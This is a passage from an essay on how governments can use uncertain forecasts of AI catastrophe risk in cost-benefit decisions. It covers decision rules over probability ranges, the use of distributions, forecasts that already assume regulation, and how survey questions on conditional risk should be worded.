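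For costs in between, the range alone doesn't determine whether to pay. One possible rule is to choose the option whose worst mistake is smaller. Suppose the tests cost £8 billion and the range is 1 to 25 percent. If the risk is really 1 percent, paying wastes about £7 billion. If it is really 25 percent, not paying loses about £21 billion, so under this rule the government would pay. With a range of 0.1 to 10 percent, paying could waste £7.9 billion and not paying could lose only £3.6 billion, so the government would not pay. The decision depends on which range the government uses, so it has to justify the range just as it would have to justify a single number.

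Some analysts instead give a full distribution, which shows how likely they think each level of risk is. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates put the risk of a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI at about 1.6 percent but preferred to present a distribution, in which the risk was more likely than not below 3 percent. A distribution shows how far further research might move the estimate. But the government still needs the distribution's mean to make an immediate decision based on expected loss.

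Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is most convincing against a policy that depends on one disputed figure. If a burdensome restriction is justified at 10 percent but not at 5, no existing survey can support it. The criticism is much weaker against a measure that imposes little burden and would be worthwhile at 1 percent or even 0.1 percent.

### Forecasts that already assume a response

A low forecast can be a poor reason to do nothing, because the forecaster may expect other people to act. Suppose a forecaster thinks strict regulation is 90 percent likely, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent with it and 11 percent without it. Her overall forecast is then 2 percent. If a minister cancels the regulation because 2 percent is so low, the chance of catastrophe rises to 11 percent by the forecaster's own estimate.

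A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay makes the same point about asteroids. If astronomers found one on course for Earth and engineers were certain to deflect it, the chance of extinction would be close to zero, but only because they would deflect it. The minister needs two forecasts, one with the measure and one without it. The difference between them is the benefit he should compare with the cost.

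Saeri and colleagues come close to estimating how much a policy would reduce the risk. Their participants put the probability of catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities at 21.5 percent without additional measures and 12 percent with practical ones, so they expected those measures to cut the risk by almost half. But the survey described the measures only as "pragmatic and cost-effective", and participants may have imagined very different policies, so the 9.5-point difference can't be used to judge any particular law.

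A world without precautions is also hard to define for AI. The same commenter observes that a company can cut its carbon emissions as a separate decision, whereas making an AI system do what its users want is part of making a good product. Some safety work would therefore continue without regulation. The survey's baseline is that existing practices continue, which is more realistic than a world with no safety work at all.

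Even well-defined forecasts can mislead if a survey asks how likely a catastrophe is "given that governments regulate AI" and given that they don't. Governments may be most likely to regulate after a frightening accident, so a forecaster who learns that they have regulated might infer that AI is more dangerous than she thought. She might then give a higher probability of catastrophe with regulation than without it, even if she believes that regulation helps. Survey organisers should instead name a specific law and ask how likely a catastrophe would be if a government adopted it on a fixed date, whatever had happened before then.
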